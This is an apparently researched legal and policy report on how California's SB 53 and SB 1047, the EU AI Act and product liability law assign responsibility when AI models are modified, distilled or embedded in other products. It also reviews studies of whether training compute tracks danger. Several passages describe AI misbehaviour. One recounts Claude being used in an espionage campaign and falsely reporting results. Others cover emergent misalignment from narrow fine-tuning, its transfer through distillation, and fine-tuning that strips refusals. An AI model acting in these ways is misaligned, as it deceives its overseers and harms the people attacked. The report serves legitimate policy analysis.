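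If neither model could have done the other's job, each contributed materially to the other's ability and to the harm. The full harm would count for both developers, because neither statute divides it into shares. Each developer's maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have depended on what it had spent training its model, regardless of how much that model did.

Now suppose either model could have handled the whole attack, and Firm C split the work to save money. Under a strict reading of SB 1047, the harm would have counted against neither developer, because each could say that its model added nothing to the ability of the other's, which was sufficient by itself. A judge could have avoided this by considering the ability of the product as Firm C had built it. SB 53 removes the problem because each model did part of the work, even though the other could have done all of it.

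SB 53 is weaker when help with a weapon is split between models. The incident must involve "a frontier model" providing expert-level assistance. If Firm A's model and Firm E's model each gave a user answers at the level of an undergraduate textbook, and only the combination amounted to an expert's plan, neither model would clearly have met this condition. SB 1047 had no expert-level condition and counted mass casualties from a weapon if a covered model had materially enabled them.

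### Whether SB 53's exclusion adds anything

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already requires the developer's conduct to contribute materially to the harm. If the model itself did not contribute materially, developing or deploying it probably did not either. The menu-translating example would therefore fall outside the definition even without the exclusion.

Courts try to give every clause some effect, and the exclusion can have a narrow one because it concerns the model, while the main definition concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose Firm A's own staff build an attack program for security tests and use the model only to summarise the results. The program escapes and does $1.2 billion of damage. A prosecutor might argue that Firm A's work on developing its model contributed to the disaster, since the tests were part of that work. The exclusion would defeat this claim because the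 model itself played no material part.

Excluding combinations in which the model contributed nothing would make little sense unless other combinations counted. SB 53's definition of "deploy" supports this reading, since it expressly covers combination with other software. Firm A therefore cannot argue that its responsibility ended when Firm C connected the model to tools. Firm C has no duties as a frontier developer, so if Firm A's duties ended at that point, no one would have those duties.

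The exclusion also covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not affect the separate duty to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If Firm C's agent escapes its user's control and kills one person, Firm A cannot use the exclusion to avoid reporting. It would have to argue that the loss of control did not cause the death, perhaps because a fault in Firm C's software did. Firm A would also find it harder to argue that this model is not its own than it would with B1's version, since Firm C runs an unaltered copy.

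### Why legislators added it

Nobody seems to have explained the exclusion publicly. It was not in the bill in July 2025, when the definition of catastrophic risk already contained the words "materially contribute". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prints the amendments the committee had agreed with Senator Wiener, and the definition there has no exclusions.

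The best clue is in the same document, where the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the definition was too broad and listed things that developers' safety plans should leave out. The list included publicly available data, "federation operation" (presumably a slip for federal operations) and "nonmaterial contribution". The enacted definition has three exclusions that match these items. They cover publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, and combined software to which the model did not materially contribute. The groups also wanted to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but extortion, theft by false pretense and cyberattacks remain in the definition.

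The match makes it likely that the exclusion was a concession to industry that borrowed its wording from SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, and the exclusion appears in the 5 September text. The July round carried out the committee's amendments, so legislators probably added the exclusion in one of the two September rounds, which fits this explanation.

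The official summaries of the late amendments do not list the exclusion for combined software among the new exemptions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared a second analysis, with the same title, for 11 September. It describes the exclusion as part of the bill, but the only examples it gives of new exemptions are public information, loss of equity value and federal activity. A summary for the full Assembly, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), repeats the list word for word. At the hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on the amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also described negotiations with the Governor's office. Neither mentioned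 combined software, nor did the opponents who testified.

The September analysis supplies a principle that would justify the exclusion. It quotes the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, which advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add beyond what earlier technology such as search engines already made possible. If a program could bring down the grid before anyone attached a model to it, the model adds no marginal risk. The trade groups had asked for the same standard in July, complaining that the bill covered abilities existing software tools already had.

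Their September letter asked for a statement that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have "substantially modified", but the Legislature did not add one. Firm A therefore has an express defence if Firm C's other software caused the harm, but not if B1's fine-tuning did.

### An espionage campaign run through ordinary tools

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a case in which the company's model Claude was one part of a larger system. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The group had connected Claude to security tools that were mostly ordinary and freely available, and had misled the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated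 that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Claude also made mistakes, including falsely reporting that it had obtained information.

Anthropic did not name the victims or put a figure on their losses, and reported no deaths. The model's share of the work is Anthropic's own estimate, which outsiders could not check. It measures activity rather than effect, so it does not show how far the group would have got with the same tools and more staff. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, which would determine whether the model was a covered or frontier model.

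On these facts the campaign would not have met either the casualty or the damage figure, and SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had caused $1.2 billion of damage in one incident, the model's contribution to the harm would be difficult to deny under SB 53's exclusion. Under SB 1047's exclusion, Anthropic could have pointed out that the tools could already break into networks. An opponent would reply that the relevant software was the whole assembly, which could not have run an attack largely by itself without the model. What the group could have done without Claude would matter more under SB 1047's "ability" wording, but nobody outside the group knows the answer.

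The human operators are a bigger obstacle under SB 53. Its cyberattack category covers only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and these attackers supervised the model at the points that mattered to them. The model also did not evade its users' control, since it was doing what they wanted. The campaign therefore probably would not have counted as a catastrophic risk, however much the model contributed. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks even when humans supervised the model, but only those on critical infrastructure.

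### The EU's layers

The EU AI Act assigns duties by each firm's role, regardless of how much a model contributed to a product. Firm A is the provider of the model, and Firm C, if it sells the agent under its own name, is the provider of an AI system. If Firm C also uses Firm E's model, Firm E has the provider's duties for that model. Firm C's duties depend mainly on what it intends the system to do. It has few duties for an agent that books meetings, but one that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" and needs risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which is a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements.

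The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which contain the one-third rule for fine-tuners, also cover models built into larger systems. If Firm A makes its model available on the EU market, it remains the model's provider when Firm C builds the model into a system, even if Firm C is the only customer. If Firm A builds the system itself, selling the system also counts as placing the model on the market.

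The exception is when Firm A clearly and unequivocally excludes the distribution and use of its model in the EU, including inside other firms' systems. If Firm C then sells a product containing the model in the EU anyway, the Commission treats Firm C as the model's provider. Firm C can therefore become the provider of a model with systemic risk without changing any weights, even though B3 can spend $40 million changing the model without becoming its provider. Firm C would have to evaluate the model and document training it did not carry out, without Firm A's help.

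Restricting who can license a model may not be enough to exclude its use in a market. Meta did not license its Llama 3.2 multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU, but it let people there use products containing them. The models could still reach the EU market inside an American firm's product, so Meta had not clearly excluded their use there.

### Taking over somebody else's system

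Article 25 of the Act deals with firms that change a system after another firm has put it on the market. The new firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although the firms may allocate the duties differently by contract.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
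- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose Firm C sells its agent for general office work, and a hospital group sets it up to rank job applicants. The hospital group becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the required paperwork. Firm C is no longer the provider of that system, but it remains responsible for the agent it sells to everyone else. Firm A remains the provider of the model throughout, because Article 25 transfers only the duties for systems.

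Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The amount of compute used does not matter. If a reseller replaced Firm A's model with Firm E's inside a recruitment system, that could easily be a substantial modification, because the new model might be less accurate or biased in a different way. A $40 million fine-tuning run would not be one if the provider had planned for it and already assessed its effects. The original provider can therefore decide in advance, to some extent, which later changes will count.

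None of this decides who compensates an injured person, since a component maker's liability in damages depends on other law.

### What the suppliers have to share

Splitting responsibility between the layers works only if Firm C can find out what is in the model. Firm A must give documentation of its model's capabilities and limitations to firms that integrate the model. A downstream provider may complain to the AI Office if the model's provider breaks the rules. A national authority may also ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model.

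The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must also specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs in order to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. That seems to require an agreement even when Firm A has published its weights for anyone to download, and the Act does not explain how Firm A could make one with strangers.

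When a firm becomes the provider of a system under Article 25, the previous provider must also cooperate with it and hand over the necessary information, unless the previous provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Firm C would have good reason to put that restriction in its standard terms. If the hospital group ignored the restriction, it would still become a provider, but it would have to complete the assessment without Firm C's help.

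### The Digital Omnibus and the missing detail

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, has postponed most of this. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

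A hospital group that turned Firm C's agent into a recruitment system would take over duties that do not apply until December 2027. Firm A's duties for the model already apply, and the AI Office can enforce them. For now, the EU regulates Firm A, the developer furthest from the applicants, more heavily than the firm that decided to rank them.

The delay also gives the Commission time to explain Article 25. Article 96 requires it to write guidelines on that article and on substantial modification, and its existing guidelines on models do not cover the questions that integrators are likely to have. Firm C might want to know whether it makes a substantial modification by giving a high-risk system a new tool, such as the ability to send rejection emails without human approval. The weights and the recruitment purpose would stay the same, but a person might no longer check each decision. Human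 oversight is one of the high-risk requirements, so this ought to count as a substantial modification unless the original provider had planned for it.

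## Who pays damages when a modified or embedded model injures someone?

To enforce SB 53, California must first show that a company is a frontier developer, and the AI Office must show that it is dealing with a provider. An injured person who sues for damages does not have to show either. She must prove that a defective product or someone's carelessness hurt her, regardless of how much compute went into the model. B1 can therefore be a defendant even where it falls below every cutoff in the safety statutes, and so can Firm D, whose distilled model SB 53 does not cover.

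Firm A does not have to pay for every injury caused by something built from its model, though. Courts have long divided responsibility between the company that made a part, the company that assembled the product, and whoever altered it afterwards. They developed their rules in cases about presses, furnaces and car seats, and lawyers are now applying those rules to AI models.

### Makers of parts in American law

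American product liability is mostly state law. A victim can claim negligence, which requires proof that the defendant was careless, or strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product however careful it was. When one company's part sits inside another company's product, courts widely follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5, the maker of a part pays for harm done by the finished product in two situations:

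- The part was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

*Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, decided by the Supreme Court of Tennessee in 2001, involved facts similar to the removal of a model's safeguards. McArthur Davis worked on a press line in a microwave-oven factory. Each of the line's Komatsu presses had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line when anything broke it. Another company, working to the factory owner's specifications, designed a layout that put a robot inside the protected area of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial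 judge ruled for Komatsu, finding that the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left Komatsu's factory. A federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee about state law, and the Tennessee court adopted section 5, finding that every court faced with the issue had accepted the doctrine.

They reasoned that a supplier that had to answer for its customers' designs would need an expert in every customer's line of business. The usual duty to avoid foreseeable injuries therefore does not require a part maker to foresee how a sound part might become dangerous inside somebody else's product. Firm A could make the same argument about Firm C's agent, since thousands of integrators may be using Firm A's model in ways it doesn't know about.

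According to the Restatement's comments, a supplier has "substantially participated" if it designed a part specially for the product, helped redesign the product around the part, or played a large role in choosing the part. Building to the customer's specifications does not count, and neither does technical advice alone. Firm A would not meet this test if it only published weights and a manual. It probably would if its engineers spent three months with Firm C deciding which actions the agent could take without human approval.

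It is harder to say when a general-purpose model is itself defective. Firm A might compare its model to a raw material, because courts have used the same doctrine to protect suppliers of safe materials that another company turned into an allegedly defective medical device. One weakness in the comparison is that Firm A trained its model to respond in particular ways and could have trained it differently, so a victim can point to a design choice. A model that regularly misreads decimal points seems defective in any product, but one that follows harmful instructions is more like a sharp knife, which can be misused without being defective.

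Firm A could also lose its protection under California's version of the rule. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, which reproduces the state's standard jury instruction and the authorities behind it, counts a missing or inadequate warning as a defect in the part. If Firm A knew that its model misread decimal points and told nobody, it could not rely on the rule.

### When somebody has altered the product

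B1 changed the model itself, so a different defence is relevant. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the older rule on strict liability, makes a seller liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change in its condition. Manufacturers rely on this when a customer has altered a product before the accident. States disagree on whether the defence works if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration.

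New York law favors manufacturers when someone else has modified their product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, and that foreseeability did not matter when somebody had deliberately bypassed a safety feature. The same court limited this rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where somebody had removed the guard from a meat grinder. It held that a manufacturer may still have to warn of the danger of using a product without its guard, even if it is not liable for the design.

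In California, the manufacturer must prove that the alteration was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable. Firm A would have great difficulty proving that removing a model's refusals meets this standard.

Even if the victim defeated the defence, she would still have to show that Firm A's model was defective when Firm A released it. She might argue that the safeguards were badly designed if anybody could remove them for $1 million. Firm A would reply that nobody knew how to make them permanent. That leaves the question of whether Firm A should have kept the weights private, which New York's original RAISE Act also raised.

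Firm A therefore has a reason to describe its model as a part rather than a product. A part maker doesn't have to foresee what integrators do with a sound part, while the maker of a complete product may have to foresee what customers do to it. An open-weight model is arguably both, because B1 can run it as it is and Firm C can build it into something else.

### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and American judges disagree on whether software is one. They have long refused to treat ideas and words as products, as in suits over video games that allegedly inspired a killing. In 2023, a California state judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California allowed product claims over social media features to proceed, reasoning that the features resembled physical goods.

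In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida surveyed this disagreement and sided with the federal judge. It treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* says the court accepted the app as a product at this early stage of the case, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the issue was still open when the case ended.

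In June 2026 a California judge used a similar distinction, between design and content, to uphold a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of its content. The distinction is harder to draw for a language model, because training produces both its manner of speaking and what it says.

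OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Its filings in twelve cases that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026 call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company made a similar argument in Florida, where it faces three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. These cases concern OpenAI's own chatbot, so they do not test whether a developer is liable when someone else embeds its model. If OpenAI won the argument, victims could still sue for negligence, which does not require a product.

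### Google and Character.AI

*Garcia* involved a company accused of supplying the model behind another firm's product. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed the language model LaMDA at Google before leaving to start the company. Google did not sell the app, but Garcia alleged in her complaint that the model behind it was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google later provided the necessary computing hardware.

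In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claims against Google. She had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so she decided only whether Google could be liable if Garcia proved them.

The judge reasoned that Google had not supplied a part if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She cited an earlier case in which a brand-name drug company did not count as the supplier of a generic drug maker's copy of its label. But the complaint also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, which was enough for a claim that Google had made a component.

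Firm A did more than publish an idea for others to imitate, because it published the weights, which are the working part of the model. Firm D is closer to the generic drug maker, because it trained its own weights on answers from Firm A's model. Someone injured by Firm D's model would have trouble showing that Firm A had supplied a part of it.

The judge also accepted that Google might have substantially participated in the integration, mainly because the complaint alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's hardware. This seems generous to the plaintiff. Under the Restatement's comments, technical services alone are not enough, and an earlier ruling from the same Florida court had cleared a company that designed car seats with the carmaker. If renting out hardware counted, cloud companies could become liable for many of their customers' products. The judge relied on the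 "considerable level of involvement" that Garcia alleged, which might not have been proved at trial.

A separate claim accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The judge found that Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that Google had this knowledge. She also contrasted Google's tailored services with Twitter's, which the Supreme Court had cleared in 2023 because Twitter offered terrorists the same platform as everyone else. An open-weight release is closer to Twitter's position. Firm A would be at more risk if it knew what B1 was selling and gave B1 special help.

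The negligence claim also survived. In Florida, anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk must take care to reduce it if they can control it. Firm A has little control over its model after releasing the weights, so a negligence claim would have to focus on the decision to release and the testing before it.

Google told reporters that it strongly disagreed with the ruling and "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle before trial (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked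 to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Other judges may find the May 2025 ruling persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### "The AI did it by itself"

A defendant might also argue that the model acted autonomously and that no person or company caused the harm. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so A, B1 and C could not use it. The law does not make any of them liable, and each can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that another firm was at fault, as A might argue about B1.

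Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle whether software is a product for claims under the act. It would also make a deployer that substantially modifies a system liable as if it were the developer. That would give B1's victims a clearer defendant if B1 counted as a deployer, though it would not necessarily release Firm A. Congress has not enacted a federal rule. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by several senators to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models. Williams and colleagues list a more modest option, in which governments clarify how existing tort law applies to modifiers.

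### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is replacing its 1985 law on defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The cutoff for products was also 9 December until a correction in May 2026, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the old date.

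Under the directive, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. Only people, not companies, can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The directive does not cover purely financial losses.

Software is a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over a network. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an earlier print of the same law, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer but do not mention bare weights. Firm A might argue that a file of numbers is information, which the recitals exclude. That argument would help Firm A little once Firm C had built the weights into a product, because a component can be "any item, whether tangible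 or intangible".

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can reasonably expect, given its foreseeable uses and some foreseeable misuse. An otherwise defective product remains defective even if it carries a warning. The victim can claim the full amount from either the manufacturer of the product or the maker of a defective component. Neither can limit its liability to the victim by contract, though the one that pays can try to recover money from the other. The component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or the product manufacturer's instructions.

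Anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases or changes the danger.

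Oddly, this definition might not cover B1's change. If Firm A's risk assessment covered the removal of refusals, as the AI Act seems to require, the change was foreseen, and B1 might not become the manufacturer by this route. B1 could still count as one if it sold the model under its own name. A court might also treat the change as a substantial modification even though it was foreseen, because the recitals describe the term without the condition about foresight.

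The words "outside the manufacturer's control" could matter more to Firm A. A manufacturer controls a modification that it "authorises or consents to", and open-weight licences usually let anyone modify the model. On a literal reading, Firm A would therefore have authorised B1's change. It could not then argue that the defect arose after release, because that defence is unavailable for substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it, but an express licence goes further than either. A court might avoid this result by requiring consent to the particular change.

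The position is clearer if B1 fine-tunes the model on Firm A's servers. Firm A carries out the modification and can update the model at any time, so it keeps control of the result.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If Firm C built such software into a commercial product, Firm C, not the software's developer, would be liable for the software's defects. A university that published a small model would probably qualify for the exemption. Firm A probably would not, even if it charged nothing, because the directive counts free supply as commercial when it is part of a business. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services would find it difficult to argue that the supply is non-commercial. As with the AI Act's open-source exemption, restrictions in the licence could also disqualify the model.

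Firm A may benefit for a few years if it released its model before the new law took effect. A model released in mid-2026 is still governed by the 1985 law, which left it unclear whether software counts as a product. If Firm C launched an app in 2027, the new law would cover the app, including any defect in the model inside it. The new directive does not specify which law would then apply to Firm A as the maker of the older component.

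### One overdose

Suppose B1 removes the refusals from Firm A's open-weight model and sells the result. Firm C builds B1's version into an app that reads a diabetic patient's glucose monitor and controls her insulin pump. The app sets the pump to ten times the right dose, and she suffers brain damage. In both systems, Firm C is the easiest defendant because it sold her the app. Whether Firm A also has to pay depends on what caused the error.

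| Source of the error | Firm A in the United States | Firm A under the new EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's original model misread decimal points | Liable for a defective part | Liable for a defective component |
| Firm A's model would have refused to set a dangerous dose, but B1 removed the refusal | Strong defence in New York, weaker in California | Liable if its licence counts as consent, or if the safeguards were defective from the start |
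| Firm C's own software lost the decimal point | Not liable | Not liable |
| Firm C's own software lost the decimal point, and Firm A's engineers had helped to design it | Liable if they substantially participated | Probably not liable as a component maker |

*The table assumes that American courts treat the model as a product and that the model and the app are both new enough for the EU directive.*

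If the original model misread decimal points, B1 would want to show that the error predated its fine-tuning. The directive lets a modifier avoid liability if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A mechanic who replaces a car's brakes could use this defence if the engine fails, but fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, so there may be no unaffected part. B1's best evidence would be a test showing that Firm A's original model makes the same mistake on the same inputs.

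If B1 removed a refusal that would have prevented the overdose, B1 is the obvious defendant alongside Firm C. Firm A's liability then depends on state law, the wording of its licence and how robust the court thinks the safeguards should have been. Its argument that B1 caused the injury is much stronger than when the model made the error on its own. In Europe, however, B1's fault would not reduce what Firm A owed the patient if Firm A's model was also defective. In the United States, a jury can often divide the blame, and states differ on whether the patient can collect all the damages from one firm.

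The two systems also differ when Firm A's engineers help design software that proves faulty. American law can hold Firm A liable for that involvement even if the model is sound. The EU directive makes a component maker liable only for a defective component, so the patient would have to show that Firm A had done enough to count as a developer of the app, or rely on national negligence law.

An injured person may not know which firm made the mistake. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order the firms to disclose evidence once her claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if a firm refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect was likely. According to the recitals, she does not have to explain how the AI system works.

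## Does the computing power spent on a change show how much danger it adds?

All the compute cutoffs are based on the assumption that a modifier who uses more compute changes the model more. If that is wrong, a cutoff can cover a harmless change like B3's Norwegian training and leave out a dangerous one like B1's removal of refusals.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission relies on compute because it reflects both model size and the amount of data in one figure, which companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission expects a modifier who passes the one-third threshold to have used a lot of new data and produced a noticeably different model. It also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and says it will look for other measures that smaller firms could use.

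The amount of compute also depends on what one counts. Under the guidelines, the total for a model with systemic risk includes all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, even compute used to generate training data that the company later discarded. For other models, it includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. If a modifier generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts under the broader definition, but the compute for the 90 discarded answers probably doesn't count under the narrower one. Neither total has to include compute used for testing or for training a separate model to score the answers.

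Several groups have run experiments since 2025 that help to show whether compute tracks danger.

### Equal runs with opposite results

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

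Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked every copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

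The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Both kinds of training used the same questions, so they must have used about the same compute, and a compute cutoff would not distinguish them. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, so a company that buys a poor dataset and checks it only for absurd answers could miss the more harmful errors.

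These runs take very little computing power. At 500 tokens each, 6,000 examples would come to 3 million tokens. For Firm A's trillion-weight model, the usual formula (6 × weights × tokens) gives 1.8×10^19 FLOP, which would cost $18 at the assumed price. B1's run uses about 55,000 times as much computing power, and even that is below SB 1047's threshold and both of the Commission's thresholds for Firm A's model.

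Later work has found the effect in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates between 16.67 and 35 percent across several models and subjects, and hardly any after fine-tuning on well-behaved data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues worked with open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion weights. They built 12 datasets of 4,100 training prompts each, covering three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task, so a model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance too.

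The tests recorded bad answers, though, which are far less serious than a blackout or 50 deaths. Emergent misalignment changes what a model tends to do but doesn't give it new abilities. People can already think of robbing a bank without an AI model's help. The change would matter more in an agent that can already run code and move money, because it could act on its bad tendencies.

The effect may also be uncommon in ordinary commercial fine-tuning. With real human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The effect also takes little training to reverse. After the insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely, and Askin and colleagues found that examples of good behavior from almost any subject and task would work. An $18 training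 run can therefore cause misalignment that a smaller run can reverse.

Distillation can pass misalignment from one model to another. Askin and colleagues misaligned one model and used it as a teacher for another, giving the student only harmless prompts. The student still picked up the misalignment, even when the teacher only scored the student's answers. However, teacher and student began as the same model, so the experiment does not show whether similar misalignment would pass to Firm D's model, which has its own weights and was trained on answers from Firm A's model.

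### A well-funded modifier who wants to do harm

OpenAI studied a much more expensive kind of change before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an adversary who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. To simulate that adversary, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make one version of the model as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking. Fine-tuning removed the model's refusals with little loss of its other abilities, as it can with other open-weight models.

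The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had more knowledge. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. A model rated "High" gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open-weight model with web browsing.

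Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 practice challenges, but it hardly improved. Its gain on a harder, professional set was within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other techniques, such as letting the model choose between several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Most failures were lapses in general competence, such as giving up too early or misjudging how long a command would take. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in those skills, so more training on hacking brought little improvement.

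Similar amounts of computing power therefore improved the model's abilities a good deal in biology but very little in hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that neither version had reached the High capability level.

OpenAI wanted to release the model it was testing, so its results call for some caution. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little training data and simple tools, so a real adversary might do better. They also acknowledge that they did no malicious fine-tuning on the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what those models could do. The original gpt-oss scored no better than an existing open-weight model on most of the biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk. But they warned that a series of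 releases could each add little risk and together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. SB 1047's "but-for" test could have had the same problem.

The comparison with o3 is also dated. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were therefore probably ahead of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. A malicious fine-tune that fell short in 2025 might not fall short if repeated on one of these newer models.

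### What the original developer leaves out

How much danger a training run adds also depends on the model it starts from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. This filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

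O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, and tested how much the models had learned. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models that relied on safeguards added after training. To test whether safeguards could be undone by accident, they also fine-tuned the models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. This quickly undid one of the leading added safeguards but made no difference to the filtered models.

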